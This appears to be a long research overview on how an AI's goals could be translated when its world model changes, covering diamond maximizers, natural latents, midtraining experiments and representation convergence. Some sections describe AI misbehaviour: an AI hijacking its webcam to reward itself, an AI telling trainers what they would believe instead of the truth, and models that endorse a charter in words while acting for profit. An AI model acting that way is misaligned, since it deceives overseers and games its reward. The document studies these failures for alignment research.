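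A LessWrong post called *Value systematization*, about how an agent's values might become simpler and more general, led to a dispute over a similar case. Someone values the turning of a particular gear, which happens to drive a piston. If another gear takes over that job, she could want either the old gear or the new one to turn. The post's author thinks she may switch from valuing the gear as an object to valuing its function, especially if the function is easier to define. (A self-repairing gear whose atoms are constantly replaced has no clear identity, but it may still be clear which gear drives the piston.) A commenter replies that her value hasn't changed and she has only learned what it was. If so, a correct translation existed all along, and the AI could have found it by asking her a well-chosen question before the change. If the author is right, the translation depends partly on how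 much she prefers simple values to the ones she already has.

### A hidden difference that matching can't preserve

Matching has a more serious problem with duplicate cases. Suppose the old model contains two states, "her own wedding ring" and "a perfect copy", worth 1 and 0. They produce the same observations, and no action turns either into the other. There are two possibilities:

- The new model has one state where the old one had two. That state can have only one value, so the AI can no longer prefer the original. This is the likelier outcome if the AI chose its new model for accurate prediction, since distinguishing the rings adds nothing to its predictions.
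- The new model also has two such states. Take any map *φ* and swap its rows for the original and the copy, along with the matching columns of *φ*⁻¹. All the predictions stay the same, so the swapped pair gets exactly the same score. One pair of maps gives the new states the values (1, 0) and the other gives them (0, 1).

The AI can't break the tie using the states' names, because de Blanc requires that only the structure of the models matter. It can choose at random, or it can average the two maps and value both rings at 0.5, which makes it indifferent to a swap. The same argument applies to any procedure that relies only on what the states do.

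The tie breaks if the model includes an event that changes one state into the other, such as a visit to a dishonest jeweler. The states then have different places in the structure, and an AI that observed the visit would have evidence about which ring was which. But if nobody saw the swap, a procedure based on the role view would erase her attachment to the original without anyone noticing.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it becomes impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Further work may remove these limits, but not the problems with the third cell and the ring, which arise because the old goal or the behavior lacks the needed information.

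### Pointing at whatever causes the examples

The nature view suggests that designers can show the AI some diamonds and have it value whatever those are, just as Putnam's speakers used "gold" for whatever their samples consisted of. On this view, designers shouldn't try to match behavior at all.

Yudkowsky chose diamond for the thought experiment in *Ontology identification* because it seems easy to define. A diamond consists of carbon atoms, each covalently bonded to four others. In the thought experiment, an AI's designers know about atoms but not what is inside them. In the AI's world model, carbon is a basic kind of object with the code 6, and the AI's goal is to maximize the number of 6-objects bound to exactly four other 6-objects.

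The AI then learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no basic objects with the code 6. If it applies the old definition literally, it will conclude there are no diamonds. A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along and go on making diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this "utility rebinding" and says nobody has a formula for it.

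Even a sensible agent would have to decide whether to count carbon-14 as carbon, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old definition doesn't settle this, because the old model had no neutrons. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* stipulates that a carbon atom may have any number of neutrons, but designers could write that rule only if they already knew about neutrons.

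The choice affects ordinary diamonds too. About 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has one more neutron than the most common form, carbon-12. If only carbon-12 counted, an atom in a natural diamond would qualify only if it and its four neighbors were all carbon-12. The chance of that is 0.989⁵, or about 95%, so the AI would place no value on about 5% of the diamond's atoms.

If the designers can't write a definition that will survive a change of world model, they might tell the AI to value the causes of certain pictures, such as pictures of diamonds. They can't have it value the pictures themselves, because it could then take control of its webcam and show itself those pictures forever. But "the cause of this picture" means something only if the AI's world model represents causes. *Ontology identification* considers AIXI, a theoretical agent whose hypotheses may be any computer programs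 that predict its inputs. Nobody knows how to search an arbitrary program for what caused a picture, so the designers would have to limit the AI to models with a readable causal structure.

Someone looking for the cause of a label would find too many. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes training an AI to recognize a strawberry. A farm grows the strawberry, one user puts it on a pedestal, and a second user sees it and labels it. The farm, the strawberry, the first user's decision and the second user's judgment all helped cause the label. An AI told to produce more of whatever causes the label could produce strawberries or people who say "strawberry".

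This is the qua problem again, and an AI can't settle it as easily as a jeweler and a customer can, because they already share a good idea of which kinds are worth talking about. Suppose every stone in the examples came from a mine. The stones then have at least these things in common:

- They are crystals of carbon.
- They are crystals of carbon that formed underground.
- They are hard, transparent and sparkling.
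- Somebody thought they were worth photographing.

Adding a laboratory-grown diamond to the examples rules out the second kind, and labeling a piece of cubic zirconia "not diamond" rules out the third. But the designers can't provide examples based on distinctions they haven't thought of. Nobody in 1900, for instance, could have included a labeled sample of carbon-14.

Another method is to search each new model for a particular structure. For a model that contains nuclear physics, *Ontology identification* describes carbon as something made of three kinds of smaller parts, six of each, that shares parts of one kind with four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron. The AI could repeat this search whenever its model changed. However, the description would exclude carbon-13 and carbon-14, even if people wanted to include them.

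The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* applies the idea to a toy problem. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. The task is to use sensor readings to identify gliders in a model that represents only cells. According to the post, the same reasoning would apply to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory. The game is a useful place to start because the researchers know all its rules and can check whether what they have found is a glider. They would have no such check on an AI that used physics nobody else understood.

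All these searches would be safer if the AI's new model were guaranteed to contain the concept its designers had in mind. Research on "natural latents" investigates when two models must share a concept.

### Keeping the person's concepts and asking her

The world-model view suggests keeping the person's concepts as they are. In the simplest version, the AI would never replace her model with a better one, so its goal would never need translating.

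*Ontology identification* describes where this could lead. An AI called AIXI-atomic has unlimited computing power but can consider only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists might have imagined them in 1900. It then sees the results of quantum physics experiments, which no simple universe of classical atoms would produce. It therefore settles on the simplest hypothesis it can consider, which is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its webcam.

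The AI wants diamonds made of classical carbon atoms. In its world model, the diamonds around it are only part of a simulation, and the real ones are in the world that contains the computer running it. The AI would choose its actions for their effect on that imaginary outside world, and nobody can say what it would do in ours. Requiring an AI to keep a concept that makes slightly worse predictions can therefore have a very large effect on its behavior.

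A better version would let the AI predict with its new model and use the person's concepts only to judge the results. People already do something like this, as when Wei Dai's father comforts a child without consulting physics. But the AI would still have to translate its predictions into the person's terms before she could judge them, or before it could judge them using a copy of her concepts. Where the translation was unclear, it could ask her. *Ontology identification* recommends asking instead of pursuing a mixture of all possible interpretations, especially when they call for different plans.

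This suits people's desires if they are like Nora's desire for tea, which is easier to apply to cases than to spell out. A diamond buyer could say whether she minded a few extra neutrons once someone had explained what neutrons are.

Some questions will be much harder. Yudkowsky compares the case of carbon-14 to that of chimpanzees. People are used to caring about whole human minds, but then they learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees share some of them, including empathy and some ability to plan, but not recursive language. Even a complete set of facts about chimpanzee brains would not determine how much to care about chimpanzees. An AI that redefined "person" in terms of parts of the brain would settle that question before anyone had discussed it. It should therefore ask people, although they may have no settled answer, like the believer in ancestral ghosts who can't choose among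 Demski's three reactions.

The AI also has to identify the people it is supposed to ask. If it defines its programmers as beings made of carbon atoms and then discovers that there are only quantum fields, it will no longer be able to identify them or the diamonds.

It need not ask about everything, though. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he can be confident Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although the two have never met. The cousin presumably values his health, and a scorpion would endanger it. De Font-Reaulx argues that most values are related in this way, so an AI can infer many of them from a few. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

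*V*(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every other outcome *x* that *o* affects

where *r*(*o*) is the value of *o* for its own sake, and Impact(*o*, *x*) is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of *x*. Suppose that catching the flu is worth −100 to a woman named Miriam, staying well is worth 0, and a vaccination would reduce her risk from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't value the vaccination for its own sake, it is worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her. An AI that knows what she thinks of the flu can work this out without ever seeing her at a clinic.

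This would help a great deal after an ontology shift. If medicine changed its whole account of how vaccines work, the AI could recalculate the value of a vaccination from the new probabilities. But the calculation has to end in things Miriam values for their own sake, and the formula provides no way to translate those into the new world model. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do when someone wants something because of a false belief, like a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless.

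Asking also works only if the AI describes the new cases truthfully. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its trainers want to know whether the sun was shining, which they can't observe. An AI could do well in training either by reporting what it believes or by reporting whatever the trainers would judge to be true.

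Suppose the trainers take warmth as a sign of sunshine and are right on every training day. The two AIs then give the same answers and receive the same rewards during training. They differ only later, on a warm, cloudy day, when the first says it was cloudy and the second says it was sunny. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that depends only on an AI's behavior can't guarantee the honest AI, even if every judgment during training is correct.

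The theorem doesn't show that the honest AI is unlikely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine how an AI works inside. But it applies directly to an AI that consults people about a model they don't understand, because they can't check what the AI describes. If it tells a diamond buyer only what she would believe, her answer will be based on that description rather than on the actual stone.

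### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks much of this worry is misplaced, because people come to care about real things without having solved any of these problems. A child who grows up with a dog usually comes to love the dog itself, not just the sight of it or the pleasure it brings. She would almost certainly refuse to press a button that would give her endless pleasure but kill everyone else. She learned from experience, with a brain that rewarded her for some things and not for others, and nobody gave her a definition of "dog" that would still apply if our theory of physics changed. Turner expects an AI could learn in a similar way.

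In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner describes how an AI might come to value diamonds and keep valuing them as it changes. The AI first learns to see and act by predicting data and imitating people. It then works through harder and harder tasks, from walking up to a diamond to solving mazes and winning at chess, and each success brings it near a diamond and earns a reward. Turner hopes that it will form a concept of diamonds that comes to influence its choices. Once the AI can change itself, it should protect this influence, since it can predict that an AI with other goals would make fewer diamonds. Turner doesn't expect it to want only diamonds, and thinks an AI with a single simple goal would be much harder to build.

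*Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* collects several replies. One is that the AI might come to value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. All of these coincided with reward in training, much as being third from the left coincided with being next to the right end. This is one of Turner's main worries too, but he thinks fairly simple changes to the training may fix it. He also asks why the AI would value glittering things instead of diamonds, rather than valuing both.

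Another reply is that new technology separates things people used to value together. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and a pet can satisfy some of the wish to care for a baby. Families in rich countries have become smaller, and few people planned this to act on their values. Others answer that most people in those countries still want children and love the ones they have.

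Even small losses could add up if an AI redesigned itself many times. One participant in the wider debate illustrated this by assuming that the AI kept 95% of its goals each time, which would leave 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, after 100 redesigns. Nothing supports the 95% figure, and Turner argues that a capable AI would try to prevent the losses.

His argument is good as long as the AI can tell which plan leads to fewer diamonds, but after an ontology shift it may be unable to. An AI that has just learned about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts before it can reject a definition for leading to fewer diamonds. Wanting to protect its goal gives the AI a reason to be careful, but doesn't help it identify which translation is faithful.

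People may also have had an easier task, because they mostly keep their everyday concepts when they learn physics. *Ontology identification* adds that some of these concepts, including a special way of representing other people, evolved together with desires that fit them. So the fact that people still love their friends doesn't show that their values would survive losing those concepts. In Turner's favor, a practical AI would probably keep several levels of description too. It would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, so "diamond" might remain a working concept however much its physics changed.

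### How values generalize in current systems

Nobody has yet tested what happens to a capable AI's goals when it replaces its entire world model. There is better evidence on the easier problem of whether goals an AI learned in one set of situations still guide it in others that it can describe with the same concepts.

An agent's goal often doesn't carry over to a new situation, or not in the way its designers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "goal misgeneralisation" and gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. As with the third cell of the corridor, two goals that led to the same behavior in training led to different behavior when the situation changed, and the agent pursued the unintended one.

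Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal an agent will pursue in such cases. They trained 108 agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents trained on one goal object and others on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often objects it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of the 24 objects, using 100 mazes per pair.

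The agents' preferences were largely predictable. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent and assumed that the agent's chance of preferring one object to another depended on the difference between their scores. Scores based on three-quarters of the data correctly predicted, for about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than color, so an agent trained on red crosses was more likely to pursue a cross of another color than a red ring. Preferences from the first stage of training also tended to persist after the second, even when the second goal object shared no features with the first.

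This gives some support to both sides. As Turner would hope, the agents formed consistent, lasting preferences. But the reward didn't make shape more important than color. That preference came from the kind of neural network, which is known to favor shape, so which of the examples' shared features the agents came to prefer depended on how the agents were built. Designers might be able to predict this choice, as Brown and Young's method does fairly well for mazes, but still be unable to rely on it matching their own.

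Designers of language models can provide examples and also describe in words what the examples are meant to show. *Alignment midtraining* adds a stage in which a model reads many documents about how it should behave before it learns from examples of the task. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of up to 110 billion parameters that chose which of five ships to send on a trading run. Some models first read about dispatchers who maximized profit, and others read about dispatchers who followed a charter with seven rules. All then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which both motives led to the same choice.

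When the motives later conflicted, the models that had read about the charter obeyed it 90% of the time, and those that had read about profit chose the most profitable ship 92% of the time. This is encouraging for anyone facing the qua problem, because it shows that a description can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

But the effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit, the first group obeyed the charter only 13% of the time. When they made the opposite change for the second group, its rate of choosing profit fell to 46%. The models also had trouble with rules they had read about but never seen in the training examples. Reading about the charter raised the largest model's obedience to two such rules from 19% to 53%, though the model followed the other five almost perfectly.

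OpenAI found a similar limit in March 2026 with a model about the size of its o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three versions of the model. One read 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well, one read about AIs that behaved badly, and one read neither. The three versions differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, but their average scores were about the same in realistic tasks where they acted as agents. Better training might produce better results, since OpenAI used only one kind of document and left out its usual safety training, and Baines and colleagues warn that their own methods may differ from those of leading AI companies. Still, an AI's values can fail to carry over to a new situation even when its world model stays the same, so it is hard to assume that they will survive a change of world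 model.

After the 2% change, one model that Baines and colleagues tested now mostly chose profit, but it recited and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. In another of their experiments, a model trained by reinforcement learning often reasoned about the charter, sometimes in phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose profit. Even if an AI translated a goal perfectly into its new world model and could explain the translation, its designers would still have to check whether it acted on the goal.

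## When two world models are sure to share a concept

De Blanc's method finds the best match between an old world model and a new one, but that match may be poor, because the new model may contain nothing that corresponds to what the old goal was about. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that a counterpart must exist in some cases. If both models make the same predictions about some part of the world, and the old concept meets two conditions, then anyone with the new model has enough information to recover the old concept. This answers part of the pointers problem for concepts that qualify.

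### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, and two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice and Bob give every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂ the same probability. But each of them uses a latent variable to explain how the two parts are connected, and Alice's latent, *A*, may be completely different from Bob's, *B*. Alice wants to be sure that *A* is a function of *B*, so that anyone who knew the value of *B* could work out the value of *A*. The two conditions are:

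- *Mediation*: for someone who knows *A*, the two parts are independent, so *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *A*) = P(*X*₁ | *A*) × P(*X*₂ | *A*).
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out *A*. In symbols, *A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. They assume that Bob's latent also mediates, meaning that it accounts for all the statistical dependence between the two parts, but they don't require it to be redundant.

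The main example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the exact states of the molecules in two regions that are not too close together. Each region contains so many molecules that measuring either one gives almost exactly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once an observer knows the temperature, the details of one region won't help her predict the details of the other, so temperature mediates.

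Different observers would come to describe a gas by the same few quantities because of how the gas behaves, more than because of how the observers think. Wentworth explains in a yearly research update, *The Plan* (2025), that every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about how they were moving. Even a superintelligence would start with slight uncertainty, and it could soon predict the gas only from the quantities that last, which are the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the container. An alien with a very different mind would have to rely on the same quantities.

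### The argument in each direction

Suppose Alice's latent *A* is natural, so she can calculate it as either *f*₁(*X*₁) or *f*₂(*X*₂) and always get the same answer. Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, so he also expects *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) to be equal every time. But in his model, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once *B* is known, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) must be too. Two quantities can be independent and always equal only if neither varies. So each value of *B* allows only one value of *A*, which means that *A* is a function of *B*. Less formally, Bob's latent has to account for everything the two parts have in common, and that includes *A*.

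For the other direction, suppose Alice wants her guarantee to hold whatever latent Bob uses, as long as it mediates. Bob could use *X*₁, which mediates because someone who already knows *X*₁ can't learn anything more about *X*₂ from *X*₁. He could also use *X*₂, for the same reason. Alice's latent therefore has to be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. So a latent that mediates comes with the guarantee only if it is natural.

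Translation can fail even in a simple case. Suppose it rains on half of all days in each of two neighboring towns, and the towns have the same weather nine days out of ten. Alice treats the western town's weather as the underlying fact and the eastern town's as an imperfect copy of it. Bob does the opposite. They make exactly the same predictions, and both latents mediate, but Bob's latent gives the wrong value for Alice's one day in ten. They can't switch to a natural latent, because none exists here. Wentworth and Lorell point out that an exact natural latent requires the two parts to share some exact constraint, such as two regions of gas always having the same temperature, and to be otherwise independent.

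A concept that fails the conditions may still translate. Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent, but few real people would think that way, and people with similar brains may share many concepts that the conditions don't guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have singled out most of the likely referents before they hear the word.

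### A coin that Carol flips 2,000 times

Hardly anything outside mathematics meets the conditions exactly, so the theorem also has an approximate version, with errors measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The redundancy error is how uncertain someone remains about the latent after observing one part. The mediation error is how far the parts are from being independent for someone who knows the latent.

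In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and works out the median, which for a coin just means the side that came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. There are two latents to compare:

1. The bias mediates exactly, because the two batches are independent for anyone who knows it. The mediation error is 0.
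2. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant. Carol can read it off the first batch exactly, and she can nearly always guess it from the second. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.058 bits.
3. According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the median by at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

The redundancy error is small because the two batches are likely to disagree only if the coin is nearly fair. With 1,000 flips, Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That range covers 6% of the possibilities, and the uncertainty within it is close to one bit, which gives roughly 0.06 bits overall. The bound of 0.12 is cautious. A more careful proof halves it, and a direct calculation gives about 0.04. For comparison,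 someone who knows Bob's latent in the rain example is uncertain about Alice's by 0.47 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the two batches. Someone who knows only that heads outnumbered tails in the first batch can still learn a lot about the second by finding out whether the first had 510 heads or 900. So in this example, anyone who thinks in terms of the bias can recover Carol's median, but the median alone isn't enough to recover the bias.

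For an AI's goal, it matters whose concept is natural. An AI that meets the theorem's other conditions can recover a person's natural concept from its own latents, however much more detailed they are. If only the AI's concept is natural, the theorem guarantees that people can express it in their terms, but not that the AI can express their concept.

### Role, nature and history again

A natural latent is defined only by its place in a pattern of predictions, and neither condition depends on what anything is made of. It can still track a hidden kind, because members of a kind are usually alike in many ways at once. Natural latents can therefore also suit the view that people care about hidden kinds, not only the view that they care about what things do.

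Suppose a goldsmith who is new to gold tests two bars. From either bar she can learn how dense gold is, how it responds to a hammer, at what temperature it melts and which acids dissolve it. Once she knows this, more tests on one bar will tell her almost nothing new about the other. These properties are therefore close to a natural latent. A chemist who makes the same predictions about the bars must have something in his model that determines these properties, and he does, since he knows that gold atoms have 79 protons. Putnam thought that natural kinds matter because deep mechanisms hold their usual features together. Where such a mechanism exists, there will often be a natural latent. Jade has no single mechanism of this kind, so a piece of nephrite reveals how jade feels but not the chemistry of the next piece, which may be jadeite.

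Like de Blanc's matching, however, the theorem can't distinguish two substances that behave alike but differ in composition, such as H2O and XYZ. This limit fits Putnam's later view that composition matters because it explains behavior, but the theorem doesn't help someone who cares about composition for its own sake.

When someone values an object's history, a shared concept is only sometimes guaranteed. A wedding ring's identity usually leaves traces in several places. The ring may have a scratch that also shows in an old photograph, and the jeweler may have a record of the engraving. While those traces exist, the ring's identity is nearly redundant across them, and an AI that predicted them as well as the owner does would have to track it. If someone secretly swaps the ring for a perfect copy, the traces are the same whichever ring the owner is wearing, so the identity is no longer redundant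 and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Theories that predict different things

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions only about *X*₁ and *X*₂. Two theories can meet this requirement even if one predicts better elsewhere, which is usually why people adopt a new theory. Einstein's theory of gravity and Newton's, for example, give nearly the same predictions about a falling apple but differ about light passing near the sun. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept is likely to outlast their theory. The concept of temperature, for instance, outlasted the theory of caloric, and people who believed in caloric expected the same thermometer readings in two corners of a room as physicists who rejected it.

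The guarantee covers less of the concept of the ghost by the fire. The man who hears his grandfather's footsteps and a plumber who hears the pipes cooling may predict the same noises in the same two rooms. If any part of the man's concept is natural, it is probably something like "whatever is making that noise tonight", which translates into the state of the pipes in the plumber's model. But the man put out a chair for his grandfather because he cares whether his grandfather is comfortable. The noises are not evidence of that either way, so the part of the concept he cares about is not guaranteed to have a counterpart in the plumber's model.

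Two world models may not share a concept if their predictions agree only approximately. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post about the theory, gives a counterexample with a cable meant to carry a million bits from *X*₁ to *X*₂. One agent is almost certain that the cable works, so that *X*₂ is a copy of *X*₁. The other is almost certain that it is broken, so that *X*₂ is unrelated to *X*₁. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, because 50 bits of evidence would persuade either agent of the other's view. But the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the second agent's is empty.

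A commenter on the post argues that a difference as small as fifty bits should be able to change a concept completely. For example, researchers can read a few pages about an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain and come away with a new ontology. If the commenter is right, the counterexample describes an ontology shift rather than a defect in the mathematics, and the theorem gives no assurance in some of the cases where people would most want it.

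In the post's partial fix, each agent builds a new latent by a standard recipe, guessing each part again from the others. In the cable example, the new latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about *X*₁ and *X*₂. A later addition to the post extends this to other cases, but the bound gets worse as the number of parts grows.

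Two agents may also disagree because they have observed different things. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that latents belong to an environment, and that language models have mostly observed human-written text rather than the physical world. Such a model might share people's concept of gold as far as it affects what they write, but be much less reliable about the metal itself.

### Chairs, pests and honesty

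*A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes Wentworth and Lorell's choice of examples. They often discuss gases and dogs but rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness, which matter more to anyone who wants an AI to share human values.

Even chairs are a difficult case, because a commenter on the post worries that rocking chairs, stools, office chairs and airplane seats have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. Dogs resemble one another because they share ancestors and genes, so a vet who has examined one dog knows a great deal about the next, while someone who has taken apart an office chair knows almost nothing about how a stool is built.

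Still, chairs do have features in common. Most seats are about the height of a human knee, and nearly all can hold a human adult. Anyone who studied a few chairs could predict this much about others, and an alien would need the concept to predict where people will sit, even if it never sat down itself. So "chair" may be approximately natural for anyone who predicts both people and furniture. The concept would then track a role, and the shape of the human body would explain what chairs have in common, as the number of protons explains what samples of gold have in common.

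Other concepts depend on people even more. A commenter on the same post says that words such as "pest" and "contamination" include a judgment that something is bad, and "honesty" a judgment that something is good. Another asks whether someone who sets an ant trap is dishonest. The trap deceives the ants, but most people wouldn't call the person dishonest, perhaps because they don't think of ants as creatures they communicate with. This commenter worries that a superintelligent AI might think of people in the same way. An AI could probably learn to predict when people would call something dishonest, but that would be a fact about people, and the AI might have no use for the concept in describing its own behavior.

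### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has proposed a rival theory of shared concepts that starts from questions. The post *Condensation* explains it with the example of an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk has to fetch every notebook with any of those tags, and the less text those notebooks contain in total, the better.

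The manager could put a complete answer to each question in its own notebook. But answers about fluid flow and about animal populations both use differential equations, so the clerk would carry the same material twice for a visitor who asked about both. It is less work to give differential equations their own notebook with both tags. Good organization therefore produces something like a library of concepts, and Eisenstat proves that any two nearly ideal ways of organizing the same answers must contain approximately matching concepts.

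Natural latents cover only information found in several places, while a condensation also has notebooks for information specific to one question. Eisenstat's aims also differ from Wentworth's. Eisenstat wants to explain what minds have in common without assuming there is one correct way to represent the world, although according to the post, his mathematics picks out a correct set of concepts wherever an ideal condensation exists. Often no ideal condensation exists. The theory also doesn't account for how much computing the clerks have to do, and its rule about fetching every tagged notebook is rather artificial.

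Eisenstat's condensation may work better for the concept of a chair. If one of the questions is where a tired visitor can sit, a notebook that covers stools and airplane seats together could be useful. But two minds can then expect to share the concept only if they want answers to the same questions, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's agents need to make the same predictions. An AI that never gets tired might not share our questions about where to sit.

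### Whether neural networks converge

Besides babies, Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, as evidence that different minds arrive at similar concepts. Huh and colleagues argued that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on the same representation of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. (Plato held that the things people perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.)

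A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and two inputs are neighbors if their lists are similar. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbors were also among its caption's ten nearest neighbors. More capable language models shared more neighbors with the vision models, but the overlap was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one pair of models on the same 1,024 examples. That is about 1.4 shared neighbors out of ten, compared with 0.1 shared neighbors by chance.

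Some of the apparent convergence may come from the size of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that when a measure compares all the inputs at once, networks with longer lists of numbers look more alike even if their representations are unrelated. Deeper networks can also score higher by chance, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and more layers mean more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions to measure what scores chance would produce. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which things are close together but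 not about the distances between them.

Koepke and colleagues found that even this agreement is coarse. When they searched for neighbors among 15 million examples instead of 1,024, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many examples, a vision model might reasonably match a photograph of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model might just as reasonably match its caption with captions about the same model of car. Pairs of models that had both learned from images, or both from text, did not show this drop. The overlap between vision and language models fell only a little when the researchers increased the number of neighbors in proportion to the number of examples, which suggests that they share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

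*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports convergence on a larger scale, in the network of short links that joins all the examples, although agreement weakens under stricter tests of distance. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the links two models share just connect an example to its nearest neighbor, so the larger-scale result mostly repeats the earlier finding. They also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend, and that the drop Koepke and colleagues found comes at least partly from the scale of the comparison, since the ten nearest of 15 million examples are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. They conclude that these studies disagree largely because some use stricter tests than others, and that whether representations converge as a whole remains open.

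Agreement on broad categories would help an AI distinguish gold rings from lemons, but it would be little use to a buyer who wants a mined diamond rather than a grown one. However, shared neighbors are a poor test of what Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees. If one network gives most weight to color and another to shape, the same object will have different neighbors in each, even if each network contains all the information in the other. The amount of overlap therefore doesn't show whether a particular concept can be translated.

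### When a new concept disturbs the old ones

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, study what happens when a machine relies on a concept that people lack. They imagine a traveler who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. This traveler expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but on a round Earth, going deep underground reduces both. Because the traveler has no concept of depth, the two familiar concepts seem to contradict each other.

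Parisini and colleagues call this *frustration*. Two known concepts are frustrated if they tend to move in opposite directions while a hidden concept moves with both, or if they move together while the hidden concept moves with one and against the other.

The researchers tested this on 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Headlines with more positive feeling tend to have less negative feeling, but both tend to increase with emotional intensity. The researchers trained one model to detect sarcasm using only the positive and negative concepts, and another that also used intensity. They compared both with features that a separate program had found in a language model without human labels. The positive and negative concepts conflicted less with those features in the model that included intensity. A test with photographs of gulls and terns gave a similar result. Both results only just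 reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049), and they appeared only when the researchers weighted the features by their relevance to the task. The evidence was stronger in 600 artificial datasets, where frustration made models limited to the known concepts less accurate.

So adding a missing concept can change how a model represents the concepts it already had. This is a problem for goals, because people often want two things that they have never needed to distinguish. The flat-earther may have always treated getting away from the South Pole and getting closer to the North Pole as one goal. Once he knows about depth, he may have to trade one off against the other, like the person whose agent learned that its corridor had five cells. Even a perfect translation of each of his concepts doesn't determine how he should weigh them.

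### Having a concept and wanting the thing

An AI can also have a concept without wanting what it refers to. A chemist may know exactly what jewelers mean by "gold" and not want to own any. The theorem guarantees only that the information is in the AI's model. It doesn't show how to find that information, and Wentworth and Lorell say agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

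*The Plan* separates these steps. Researchers would first learn to read an AI's internal concepts and choose one that makes a good goal. Then they would redirect the AI's planning toward it, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search. This assumes the AI has a general planning process that its designers can point at a new target.

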